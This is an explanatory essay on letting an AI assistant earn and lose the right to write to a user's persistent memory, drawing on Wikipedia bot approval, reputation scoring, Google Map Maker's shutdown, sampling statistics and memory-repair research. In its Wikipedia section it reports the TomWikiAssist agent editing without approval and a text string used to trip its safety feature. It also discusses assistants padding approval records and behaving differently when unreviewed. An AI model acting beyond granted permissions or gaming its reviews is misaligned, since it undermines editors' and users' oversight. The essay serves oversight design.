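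The proposal's order resembles the five steps for an assistant, but its threshold is loose, since five rejections in 50 edits are compatible with a true rejection rate of nearly 20%. One critic wrote that contributors should start with some power and lose it only if they kept making bad edits, because treating everyone as a suspect puts newcomers off. Another doubted that newcomers could do much harm, since voting already corrected their mistakes. According to the proposal, nobody could earn privileges if too few people rated each other. An assistant would have the same problem if its user ignored her queue.

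### How Wikipedia approves bots

English Wikipedia's approval process for bots is the closest precedent for giving an assistant write access, because the writers are automated. Someone who wants to run a bot submits a request stating exactly what it will do. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, which is made up of volunteers with relevant technical experience, usually allows a short trial. The operator watches the bot during the trial, reviews its edits and repairs any mistakes, and others can comment. The group then approves or declines the task.

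Approval applies only to that task. A bot with permission to remove deleted categories from articles needs further approval before it can remove deleted files, even though the two tasks are similar. The bot's user page must prominently identify its operator, who remains responsible for repairing any damage. If both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years, the approval lapses.

For an assistant, such a request might read "save inferences about taste in music, film and food, drawn only from the user's own messages, for 30 days". This is specific enough for a reviewer to notice when an entry falls outside it. The request should also name the team at the company that will repair the damage if the trial goes badly, since the user can't be expected to find every wrong entry herself.

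Under the policy, operators of bots with administrator rights demonstrate the bots, where practical, in a dry run without those rights. This rule is also worth copying for an assistant, which could log the entries it would have saved, without using them, for reviewers to judge. A dry run can't spoil a training plan, but it doesn't show how users react to entries in use.

Wikipedia's process has a weakness that operators of agent memory should avoid. The group that approves bots decides the length of each trial case by case, and a short trial can expose a bot that breaks every tenth page but probably not one that breaks every thousandth. Once a bot is approved, the site hides its edits from the list of recent changes by default, so they get less scrutiny right after the trial.

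The process also depends on someone applying for approval. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, built with Anthropic's Claude, edited articles and created several new ones without approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts how volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated. Wikipedia blocked the account indefinitely after editors found that it was running unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, and the agent acknowledged on its blog that it had not filed for approval.

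Wikipedia's rules were written for fast, high-volume programs, but this agent worked at a human pace. It also volunteered the full name of its supposed operator, which editors couldn't rely on because an agent can make up a name. If several agents can write to one user's memory, the platform should therefore identify each writer from the platform's own login records and ignore what the agent writes about itself.

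Later that month, English Wikipedia banned the use of AI to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copy-editing and translation, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). Editors may still accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own (Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes the wording). This rule is close to the distinction between stated facts and inferences, since it separates what a person wrote from what a model would add.

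### Scoring writers by what others keep

Counting edits rewards activity, and elections take time. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) proposed a third method, which scores contributors automatically by whether later editors keep their work. Nobody has to rate anyone, because leaving a paragraph in place while revising an article counts as approval of it.

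Each time somebody revises an article, the authors of up to ten preceding versions gain reputation for any of their text that is still there:

gain = 7.85 × s × L^0.6 × ln(1 + R)

The terms are:

- s, the share of the author's new words that survive in the later version
- L, the number of words the author added
- R, the reputation of the person who made the later revision

If someone adds 100 words and the next editor, whose reputation is 1,000, keeps 80 of them, the author gains about 690 points. If the next editor were a newcomer, with the starting reputation of 0.1, the gain would be about 9.5. Because of the exponent of 0.6, doubling the length of a contribution raises the gain by only about half.

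This formula can only add points, and it misses useful work such as reverting vandalism, which contributes no new text. A second one, applied over the next three versions, therefore scores every kind of change:

change in reputation = 5.23 × k × D^0.6 × ln(1 + R), where k = (2.2 × b − a) / D

D is the size of the edit, measured roughly in words changed. b is the distance between the later version and the article before the edit, and a is the distance between the later version and the article just after the edit. If the later editor leaves the edit alone, a is zero, b equals D, and k is 2.2. If the later editor undoes it completely, b is zero, a equals D, and k is −1, which the system then multiplies by 19.09. One complete reversal therefore cancels the gain from almost nine untouched edits of the same size. An author whose paragraph is rewritten usually still gains, because the new version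 remains closer to the author's version than to the article without the paragraph.

Adler and de Alfaro tuned the system's constants on the Italian Wikipedia, then used 4.8 million revisions of the French one to test whether an author's reputation at the time of an edit predicted how long the edit would last. Measured by the amount of text affected, other editors quickly undid 5.7% of all editing by people with accounts, compared with 23.9% for authors in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale.

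Work by low-reputation authors was about four times as likely to be quickly undone, but roughly three quarters of it still survived. It also made up only 32% of all quickly undone work. The score would be useful for deciding whose edits to check first, but it is much too imprecise to justify exempting anyone from checks.

Part of the imprecision comes from newcomers. The system has to give them almost the lowest possible score, the same as people with a proven record of bad edits, because otherwise offenders would open new accounts to improve their standing.

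The researchers also had seven volunteers rate 680 Italian revisions. The volunteers judged 66% of the quickly undone edits by low-reputation authors to be bad. They judged only 16% of those by other authors to be bad, and 68% to be good. Editors undo good work for many reasons, for example to update an article on a current event. A user's deletions from persistent memory are similarly ambiguous, because she too may delete good entries.

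A plain count of edits predicted reversals nearly as well as the reputation score. On the French Wikipedia, other editors quickly undid 21.6% of the work by contributors with low edit counts, compared with 23.9% for those with low reputation. Adler and de Alfaro argue that edit counts did well only because nobody had a reason to inflate them, and that contributors would make pointless edits if their rights depended on the total. They are probably right, but nobody was trying to game the reputation score in these records either.

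Adler and de Alfaro's method depends on later editors, and memory has few of them. An entry can survive for a year because nobody has looked at it. The assistant may also keep the entry each time it rewrites its own summary, but the formulas give no credit when the later editor is the same person, and a memory score shouldn't either. The score should count survival only after the user has seen the entry, or an answer that openly relied on it, and had a chance to object. It should then weight the user's reaction by how well she catches errors, much as the formulas weight each revision by the later editor's reputation.

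### Reaching a threshold without earning trust

People are tempted to pad any published count. On English Wikipedia, an account generally needs 500 edits and 30 days before it may edit anything about the Palestine–Israel conflict. The Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's highest panel for disputes, revoked one editor's access for gaming this requirement, as its page *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* records. One arbitrator noted that the account's 502nd edit was on the restricted topic. Another had abstained because the evidence seemed weak, so the case shows that padding can be hard to prove even though it is easy to do.

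The committee allowed an administrator to restore the access after 500 "substantive" edits. Counting edits can be automated, but somebody has to judge which ones are substantive.

An assistant could pad its record without intending to. Most conversations contain plenty of safe facts to record, such as "User writes in English" or "User uses a laptop". Fifty-nine correct inferences like these would reveal nothing about how the assistant handles two late nights. The problem would get worse if a developer trained the model to win approvals, because training would then favour proposals nobody could object to.

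An operator can borrow some defences from the German rules about spacing and variety. It can limit how many entries from one conversation count, require the entries to span several weeks and subjects, and leave out the newest ones until the user has had time to correct them. It should also draw the test sample at random from all the entries of that kind that the assistant proposed, so that easy ones can't crowd out the rest.

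Secrecy is another possible defence. Dobusch quotes the researchers Kraut and Resnick, who suggest that hidden criteria and unpredictable rewards lead to less gaming than predictable ones. Hidden criteria can seem unfair when they are used to judge people, but an assistant's operator can publish the rule for users and auditors while keeping it, as far as possible, out of the model's instructions and training data.

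A long record can also be worthless if nobody has checked it. On Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor wrote 206 fabricated articles over more than ten years, mostly on Russian history, and made up a great silver mine. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that she used at least four accounts, which made one another look credible. A novelist exposed the hoax when he checked the sources and found, for example, a paper on modern automated mining cited as a source on medieval methods.

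Her text had survived for years, so a score based on survival would probably have rated her highly wherever other people edited her articles without checking what she had written. Time alone adds no evidence, so an entry that has spent two years on a memory page the user has never opened is no better supported than it was on its first day.

### How many clean writes are enough

Suppose a careful reviewer checks n inferences and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, about 3/n, which is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the result. The limit is just under 5% after 59 inferences without an error and just under 1% after 299. At 12 inferences a week, reaching those counts takes about 5 and 25 weeks.

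These figures hold only if the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only some, the clean run limits only the errors she would have noticed, so the operator has to divide that limit by her catch rate to cover all errors.

| Catch rate | What 59 clean approvals show | Clean approvals needed to show an error rate below 5% | Time at 12 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Error rate below 5% | 59 | 5 weeks |
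| 80% | Below about 6% | 74 | 7 weeks |
| 13.6% | Below about 37% | 440 | 37 weeks |

The last row uses the catch rate of the testers who approved Claude Code's commands. An assistant that gets 20% of its inferences wrong has about a one-in-five chance of getting 59 approvals in a row from such a reviewer, compared with about two in a million from a perfect reviewer.

The catch rate is an estimate. A user who stopped 16 of 20 audit items may have a true catch rate as low as 56%, and at that rate 59 clean approvals show only that fewer than about 9% of the inferences are wrong. If she stopped 3 of 20, her true rate could be as low as 3%, and her approvals would set no useful limit on the error rate. Approvals are evidence only to the extent that the operator knows the reviewer's catch rate, so they shouldn't count towards promotion if nobody has measured it.

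Requiring a perfect run also fails many good assistants. An assistant with a 2% error rate has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 writes without a mistake. The operator can allow some mistakes if the test is longer. Allowing one error in 93 writes, or two in 124, gives the same assurance that the error rate is below 5%, and raises that assistant's chance of passing to 44% and 55%, respectively.

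The operator should fix the length of the test in advance and count every error in it. If the operator instead restarts the count after each error and promotes the assistant whenever it reaches 59 writes in a row without an error, an assistant with an error rate of exactly 5% would be promoted after about 390 writes on average, or some 33 weeks. Even a much worse assistant would be promoted eventually.

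The calculation also assumes that writes are independent, but one misunderstanding may produce "User has insomnia", "User should avoid evening exercise" and "User is tired at work". If entries came in groups of three that were right or wrong together, 59 of them would count as only about 20 independent entries, and the upper limit would rise from 5% to 14%. Counting only one inference per conversation would reduce this problem but lengthen the test.

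The operator can calculate the target from the decision rule for holding writes instead of picking a round number such as 5% or 1%. The table varies only the harm. It keeps the cost of a review and the value of a correct entry from the earlier example, with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

| Harm if the entry is wrong | Review stops being worthwhile below this error rate | Clean approvals needed | Time at 12 a week |
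|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9% | 40 | 4 weeks |
| 20 minutes | 4.6% | 80 | 7 weeks |
| 50 minutes | 1.9% | 200 | 17 weeks |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.009% | About 40,000 | 64 years |

If an assistant wrongly deletes the record of a nut allergy, a modest estimate of the harm is ten thousand minutes, or about a week of someone's life. No one user could ever supply enough evidence to justify letting an assistant delete such a record. This is the practical reason, apart from consent, to exclude some kinds of write permanently.

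For ordinary inferences, an operator can combine evidence from many users, because the same assistant writes for all of them. If the assistant made 12 inferences in a week about each of a thousand consenting users, the operator could choose 300 of the 12,000 at random and ask the users concerned to check them carefully against their own words. Those checks would be better evidence than thousands of approvals from people who may not have read what they approved.

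An average can still hide users for whom the assistant does badly. Someone who shares an account with her son, writes crime fiction or switches between two languages may get far more false inferences than most. The operator can use the combined evidence to set the assistant's starting step for everyone, and keep it lower for any user whose corrections suggest a problem. An assistant's good record gives the operator a reason to offer a promotion with fewer reviews, but users should be able to refuse it.

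### When the writer changes

MusicBrainz's failed proposal was meant to address bad editors who come back under a new name. Assistants raise the opposite problem, because an assistant keeps its name when the model behind it changes. The new model has written none of the entries that earned the old one its privileges.

The operator's trust is based on the record of a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. If any of these changes in a way that could affect what the assistant records, the new combination has yet to earn that trust. Replacing "note useful facts about the user" with "build a detailed picture of the user" changes only one line of the instructions but could double the number of inferences. Connecting a mailbox doesn't change the model but exposes it to text from strangers.

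A Wikipedia editor silenced the agent TomWikiAssist with a string of text designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude. When another editor tried the same string days later, it had no effect. According to The Wikipedian, one of the editors then found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between.

Wikipedia's bot policy lets operators make small fixes freely, but they should discuss larger changes first and usually need to file a new request for a completely new task. Those who run bots with administrator rights must also watch them closely after code updates. This works reasonably well for conventional programs because a small fix usually has a small, predictable effect. But a small change to a language model's instructions can have a large effect, so the operator of a memory system needs stricter rules.

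| Change | Effect on write privileges |
|---|---|
| New model | Return to step 2 and test inferences again |
| New instructions about what to remember | Hold inferences for review until a new sample passes |
| New tool or connected account | Keep existing privileges for the user's own messages, and hold writes that draw on the new source |
| New review screen | Keep privileges, but measure the catch rate again before counting more approvals |
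| New colours in the settings menu | None |

A new model can keep the privilege to save facts the user has stated only if it passes a test before release. These writes are the easiest to test because a program can check many of them against the user's own words.

Frequent model updates make testing with a single user impractical. If a company replaces the model every three months, her 12 inferences a week add up to only 156 before the count restarts, well short of 299. The company can instead keep a set of past conversations, with the users' permission, and entries that those users have checked carefully. It can then run each new model on the conversations without saving anything. The earlier verdict still applies to any entry that both the old and new models propose. Somebody has to check the entries that differ, and those checks matter most because they cover what has changed.

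Developers should not use the test conversations to improve the instructions. If they try ten versions and keep the one that does best on the test set, its score will partly reflect luck, and the error rate with real users will probably be higher than the test showed. A writer that behaves well under review may also behave differently without it, as Google found when a trusted Map Maker user put a prank on its public map.

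The operator can apply these rules only if it knows which version wrote each entry. Each entry's provenance should include the model version, the instruction version, the step the assistant was on, and whether anybody reviewed the write. A company that rents its model from a supplier also needs either notice of updates or a fixed version. Otherwise the model could change in the middle of a 25-week test, and the operator would count two assistants' work as one assistant's record.

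## Withdrawing privileges and repairing the memory

Google checked each Map Maker contributor's first edits. Once a contributor had enough approvals, Map Maker published their later edits automatically, according to The Journal's *A peeing droid has caused Google to suspend its map editing service*. In April 2015, the map near Rawalpindi, Pakistan, showed a trusted contributor's drawing of Android's robot mascot urinating on an Apple logo.

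Google removed the picture and suspended automatic approval and user moderation in every country. AFP's *Mischief makers prompt Google to halt public map edits* (2015) reported that every edit then had to wait for a manual review, which took longer and produced a backlog. On 12 May Google closed editing altogether. Search Engine Land's *After Several Public Google Maps Hacks, Google Forced To Suspend Map Maker* (2015) reprints the statement in which Google explained that its team lacked the "capacity to review edits at roughly the rate they come in".

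Google had other reasons to worry, since spam attacks on the map had been escalating for months. But closing Map Maker stopped honest mappers everywhere and didn't fix the weakness in Google's business listings. Another prank that spring had placed Edward Snowden in the White House on the map, and according to Search Engine Land it exploited those listings.

Map Maker reopened on 10 August in six countries and later in 45 more (The Map Room's *Google Map Maker Is Now Closed*). This time Google relied mainly on "regional leads", moderators it chose for the quality of their past contributions. It added countries as it found leads for them. Contributors could change a place's name but couldn't draw or reshape areas on the map, according to AppleInsider's *Google reopens Map Maker with new safeguards to block controversial edits*. The service closed for good on 31 March 2017, when Google was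 moving many of its features into Google Maps.

The reopening arrangements would have been a better first response than the shutdown. They restricted the kind of edit behind the prank and matched the number of edits to the number of people who could check them. An assistant's operator has even less capacity for review. If one bad inference led the operator to hold all 40 weekly writes for review, and the user reviewed ten a week, the queue would grow by 30 a week. Before granting a privilege, the operator should work out how many writes would return to review if it withdrew that privilege, and who would review them.

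### Noticing trouble after promotion

Once the assistant can save a type of write without review, the most dependable way to find its mistakes is to keep reviewing a random sample. Suppose the operator samples 10% of the writes and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the sample. Each wrong write then has an 8% chance of being caught, so the assistant makes an average of 12.5 wrong writes up to and including the first one caught. If it saves 12 inferences a week and 20% are wrong, it makes 2.4 wrong writes a week, and the first catch takes about five weeks on average.

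That is only the average. About one time in 20, the first catch takes more than 36 wrong writes, or 15 weeks.

Sampling every kind of write at the same rate also wastes reviews on kinds that have gone well for a year. Suppose four of the 12 inferences are of a kind the operator has just promoted, and 20% of those four are wrong.

| Share of the new kind sampled | Reviews a week | Wrong writes up to the first catch | Average time |
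|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 12.5 | 16 weeks |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 3 weeks |
| 100% | 4 | 1.25 | Under 2 weeks |

Sampling half of the new kind and 10% of the other eight inferences takes 2.8 reviews a week, which fits within the user's ten. The operator can reduce the sampling rate for the new kind as its record grows. Sensitive kinds, such as health inferences for a user who has opted in, should keep a high rate permanently because each error does more harm.

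One caught error doesn't prove that an assistant has become less reliable, since even a good one makes mistakes. A workable rule is to act if the reviewer finds at least two errors in a batch of 20 sampled writes. If the reviewer again catches 80% of errors, an assistant that gets 2% of its inferences wrong would trigger the rule in about 4% of batches, and one that gets 20% wrong would trigger it in about 85%.

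Twenty samples from one user can take months to collect, but a fault in a new model usually affects many people, so reviewers can pool samples across users. With 1,000 consenting users, a 1% sample contains 120 inferences a week. If 20% of them were wrong, reviewers would find about 19 errors in the first week. The pooled sample would still miss a fault that affects one person, such as a user whose son has started using her account.

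Her reactions can reveal that sort of fault. If she tells the assistant "I was only up watching the cricket", she has corrected an entry, and the software should count the correction against the kind of write that produced the entry. It can also look for contradictions without asking her. If the assistant has inferred that she works from home and she keeps mentioning her train to the office, one of the two records needs attention, but the contradiction doesn't show which, because she may have changed jobs.

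A rise in deletions is easy to measure, but it may not mean that the memories are inaccurate, since a redesigned memory page can also prompt users to clear out entries. Comparing deletions of inferences with deletions of stated facts helps distinguish the two causes, because a general clear-out should raise both.

All these signals depend on the user knowing what the assistant has stored, and asking the assistant is not a reliable way to find out. In *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agent memory, an agent described what its memory held on a topic, and a model scored the answers for completeness, sources and invented details. The five memory systems scored between 66% and 84%. A month with no corrections or deletions may only mean that the user hasn't seen the bad entries.

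### Withdrawing privileges by degrees

The response should be as narrow as the evidence allows.

| What the operator finds | Response | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Too many errors in one kind of write, such as inferences about work | Return that kind to review | All other saving |
| Errors in several kinds, or an unknown cause | Return all inferences to review | Saving stated facts |
| Wrong stated facts, planted text saved as the user's words, or a failure of the permission checks | Stop the assistant's own writing | The user's direct requests to remember or forget |

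If three of the week's writes are inferences about work, returning them to review adds a minute and a half of reading. If all 12 inferences were returned, the four pieces of imported content already in the queue would bring the total back to 16 writes, and the user would again read only ten. The operator should therefore limit the assistant to six inferences a week while this response lasts, or move harmless ones back to provisional saving.

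Stopping all writing may do less harm than a queue that nobody reads. The user can still ask the assistant to remember her new address, and the assistant can still use what is already in memory, including any bad entries. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) points out that blocking a write can't erase information already stored. If the bad entries could affect tonight's training plan, the operator also has to take them out of use.

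Some errors call for action after a single case, without waiting for a second error in a batch of 20. An assistant should never have the privilege to delete a record of a nut allergy on its own initiative, so one such deletion means that the software enforcing the permissions has failed.

### What should restore a privilege

Stack Exchange's automatic review bans end after a set number of days, which may be long enough for a person to become more careful. A model doesn't improve by waiting, so before restoring a privilege, the operator needs an explanation of the fault, a change that addresses it, and new evidence that the change worked.

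The operator can begin by running the corrected assistant on the conversations that led to the bad entries. If it still records insomnia when a user mentions two late nights, the correction has failed and testing can stop. Passing shows only that the known cases are fixed, so the assistant must then pass the test for a first promotion on different conversations. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, that test required 74 clean approvals to show an error rate below 5%. Writes from before the correction shouldn't count toward that total.

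At three a week, one user would need almost 25 weeks to supply 74 work inferences. Pooled samples and stored past conversations can supply them sooner if the fault was general. The agent should first regain only provisional saving, with heavy sampling, and a second failure for the same reason should require a longer test.

Sometimes the assistant wasn't at fault. If the son's questions about A-level chemistry produced the strange entries, the remedy is a separate account for him, and holding the mother's inferences for months would achieve nothing. An operator should also reverse a withdrawal at once if the reviewer turns out to have rejected true entries.

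### Finding the writes that went wrong

Withdrawing a privilege protects the memory from new errors but leaves the old ones in place. Suppose the operator changed the assistant's instructions on 2 March, and a sampled review caught the insomnia entry on 6 April. In those five weeks the assistant made 60 inferences. About 12 were wrong, and the reviewer has found one of them.

The repair has to start from 2 March. If each entry's provenance includes the model and instruction versions, the operator can list every inference written under the new instructions. Otherwise, the operator has to guess when the problem began, perhaps by checking a few entries from each week until the errors become less frequent.

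Reviewing only the 60 suspect entries is more practical than sending the whole memory back for review. A user who reads ten entries a week would finish the suspect ones in six weeks. A year's inferences, at 12 a week, come to 624, and reviewing them all would take her more than a year even if nothing new arrived. Wikipedia had a similar surge of old edits sent to review when Flagged Revisions was switched on.

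The operator can shorten this by sorting the 60 entries by possible harm. It should immediately stop the assistant from using the few that could do real damage, and show those to the user first. Doubtful entries about music can go back to provisional status. A checker can compare the rest with the original conversations, although the checkers that Liu and Zhao tested would have missed most of the unsupported entries.

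### Entries built on a bad entry

An assistant may have used the entry "User has insomnia" to write "User should avoid evening exercise", and deleting the first entry does not remove the second. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace such consequences. The software records which memories the agent used at each step and what that step produced. After someone identifies a faulty memory, the method follows these links forward. It keeps conclusions that have other support, takes unsupported ones out of use, and redoes the steps that the final answer depended on.

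They tested it on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with at least one bad memory that had changed the agent's answer. A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained all the right facts and none of the false ones.

| Repair method | Cases recovered | Good memories kept | Recovered cases that failed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% |
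| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% |
| Have a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Trace the recorded links | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% |

Erasing everything did badly because the agent also needed the good memories. The last column shows the results when the researchers asked the same question again using the repaired memory. More than a quarter of the cases that tracing had fixed failed again, mostly where an out-of-date record had survived a failed update. Redoing nearly all the agent's steps cut that share to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. For a single user's memory, the extra computing is probably worthwhile.

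These results provide less evidence about derived memories than the method's design suggests. The method examined 143 derived memories, found that 141 kept some trusted support, and took none out of use. The support check is also lenient, since one good source is enough even if it supports only part of an entry. If "User should avoid evening exercise" were based on both the insomnia entry and a true remark that she goes to the gym at eight, the remark alone could keep it in use. A personal assistant should require support for the whole entry.

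The researchers also identified the faulty memories for every method, and the software had recorded all the links. An operator who didn't keep such records can't use the method.

### Restoring earlier versions

An append-only log makes all of this much easier, because the software adds a new line for each change and never overwrites an old one. When the assistant replaces "User lives in Leeds" with "User lives in Bristol", the log keeps both entries, along with the time of the change and the reason for it. The software produces the current memory by applying all the changes in order. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that stores its memory this way, so an operator can trace any fact to the step that created it.

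The log lets the operator rebuild the memory without the bad writes and keep everything else. Returning the whole memory to its state on 1 March would be simpler, but it would discard about 120 facts that the user had stated since then. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system of this simpler kind in *ChronoMem*. It saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write and drops all later versions when it restores an old one. That suits a memory that an attacker has filled with rubbish. Restoring entries one at a time is better when there are a dozen bad inferences among hundreds of good entries. Su and colleagues mention that Google's Vertex AI platform for developers already supports this.

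ChronoMem also accepts requests in plain language, such as "undo the update about Paris". On one set of long conversations, it picked exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time. A dated list of changes with an undo button beside each would be more reliable.

Restoring an earlier version of the memory works better than telling the model to ignore what it has learned since. When Su and colleagues tried both with a small Llama model, its answers scored 36.1 out of 100 for agreement with the correct ones after a restoration, but only 2.3 after the instruction. Even the higher score is poor, partly because the system had often restored the wrong version.

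Recovery is still a neglected part of memory research. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and none reported how well recovery from a bad memory worked. Wang and colleagues published their results two months later.

### Why the original sources matter

Removing a wrong entry often leaves a gap, which the assistant needs the original material to fill. Even with that material, it may fail. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated detecting that a stored value is out of date from working out the right new value. In one example, a user defines her "important contacts" as people she has had a certain number of one-off meetings with in a recent period, then changes the definition. A memory system that detected no such changes gave the right value 7.5% of the time. One that detected nearly all of them, and used its model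 to derive the values again, was right 6.7% of the time.

None of the four open models tested got more than a quarter of these changed values right. Exact calculation from the stored records got at least 91% right, and programs that the models wrote for the purpose closed most of the gap. Claude models were nearly as accurate as exact calculation if they could see all the relevant records. A program should therefore handle anything that depends on counting or dates. Nobody can calculate whether the user has insomnia, so the operator should leave that entry blank.

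Memories that the software keeps rewriting are the hardest to repair. The operator can delete the mistaken entry about insomnia from a list, but in a summary the mistake may survive as "prefers gentle exercise, tires easily and avoids late evenings", mixed with things the user really said. Lam and colleagues point out that errors accumulate in a repeatedly rewritten memory, as they did in Liu and Zhao's rewriting tests, whereas an error in a fixed store affects only the answers that retrieve it.

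An operator can still use summaries if it treats them as disposable. The log and the separate entries remain the authoritative memory. After a repair, the software discards the summary and writes a new one from the corrected entries, because patching the old summary would keep any errors already in it.

### When the user asks for a deletion

The user can also start a repair by asking the assistant to forget or correct something. Goel and colleagues tested how often this works. An agent first read several conversations containing linked facts. In a final conversation, the user changed one fact and asked the agent to forget another. The researchers questioned the agent before and after this final conversation, and counted a success only if it had known the right answer beforehand.

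| Memory system | Deletions that took effect | Edits that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations kept in the prompt | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 19% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 47% | 3.0% |

Some of the zeros reflect the test setup. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID number, but the researchers didn't connect that function. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if it receives the exact text, which users don't supply in conversation, and the simple prompt method had no way to delete anything. MilaMem, the best performer, is the researchers' own prototype. The table is good evidence that an assistant may not forget something when asked, but it doesn't rank the products reliably.

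The questions behind the edit figures were about facts that depended on the one the user had changed. For example, if a user had announced a move to Bristol, the question might be about her commute. An answer that mentioned both the old and the new version failed. A system could therefore record every correction accurately and still score close to zero. None of the systems solved this problem, which is the same one described earlier for derived entries.

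Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, set a stricter test with 135 requests, including some to forget conclusions the user had never stated. To pass, a system had to remove the information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts, and withhold the deleted information when asked trick questions. No system passed on more than two of the requests (1.5%). Some left copies behind, and others deleted far too much.

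Even a thorough deletion may leave enough evidence to work out what was there. *MemCut* (2026) tested deletion on 456 secrets written to leave traces elsewhere in a conversation. After the disclosure and ten more passages chosen by a model were removed, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be recovered from the rest. Ordinary facts may be easier to remove, but an inference is drawn from other remarks, which can remain after it is deleted. If the user deletes "User has insomnia" and her remarks about two late nights remain, the assistant can draw the same conclusion again. The software should keep a note of her deletion where only the check on new writes can read it, because putting "Don't record that the user has insomnia" in the assistant's prompt would reveal what she deleted.

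The append-only log preserves information that the user may want deleted. MilaMem, for example, hides deleted memories from search but keeps them in its raw log. This is right for an operator's repairs, which may need to be undone. But when the user asks for something to be forgotten, the software should erase it from the log, the saved versions and any entries built on it. The operator can also limit how long the log keeps old versions. A year would cover most faults, and keeping versions longer would add more risk for the user than benefit for repairs.

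### Telling the user

The user needs to know about a repair, because she may have acted on the bad entries and can correct mistakes the operator missed. A useful notice for the March fault might read: "Between 2 March and 6 April, your assistant saved some conclusions about you that you hadn't stated. We have removed 'User has insomnia', which it used to lighten your training plan. Three others need your answer."

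She can then ask for a new plan. If the assistant had also told her manager that she sleeps badly, the notice must say so, since only she can put that right. The notice can leave out some of the doubtful guesses about her taste in music, but she should be able to open the full list and restore anything the operator removed by mistake. It should also tell her that the assistant's inferences are under review again and roughly how many review requests to expect each week, so that she doesn't mistake them for another fault.
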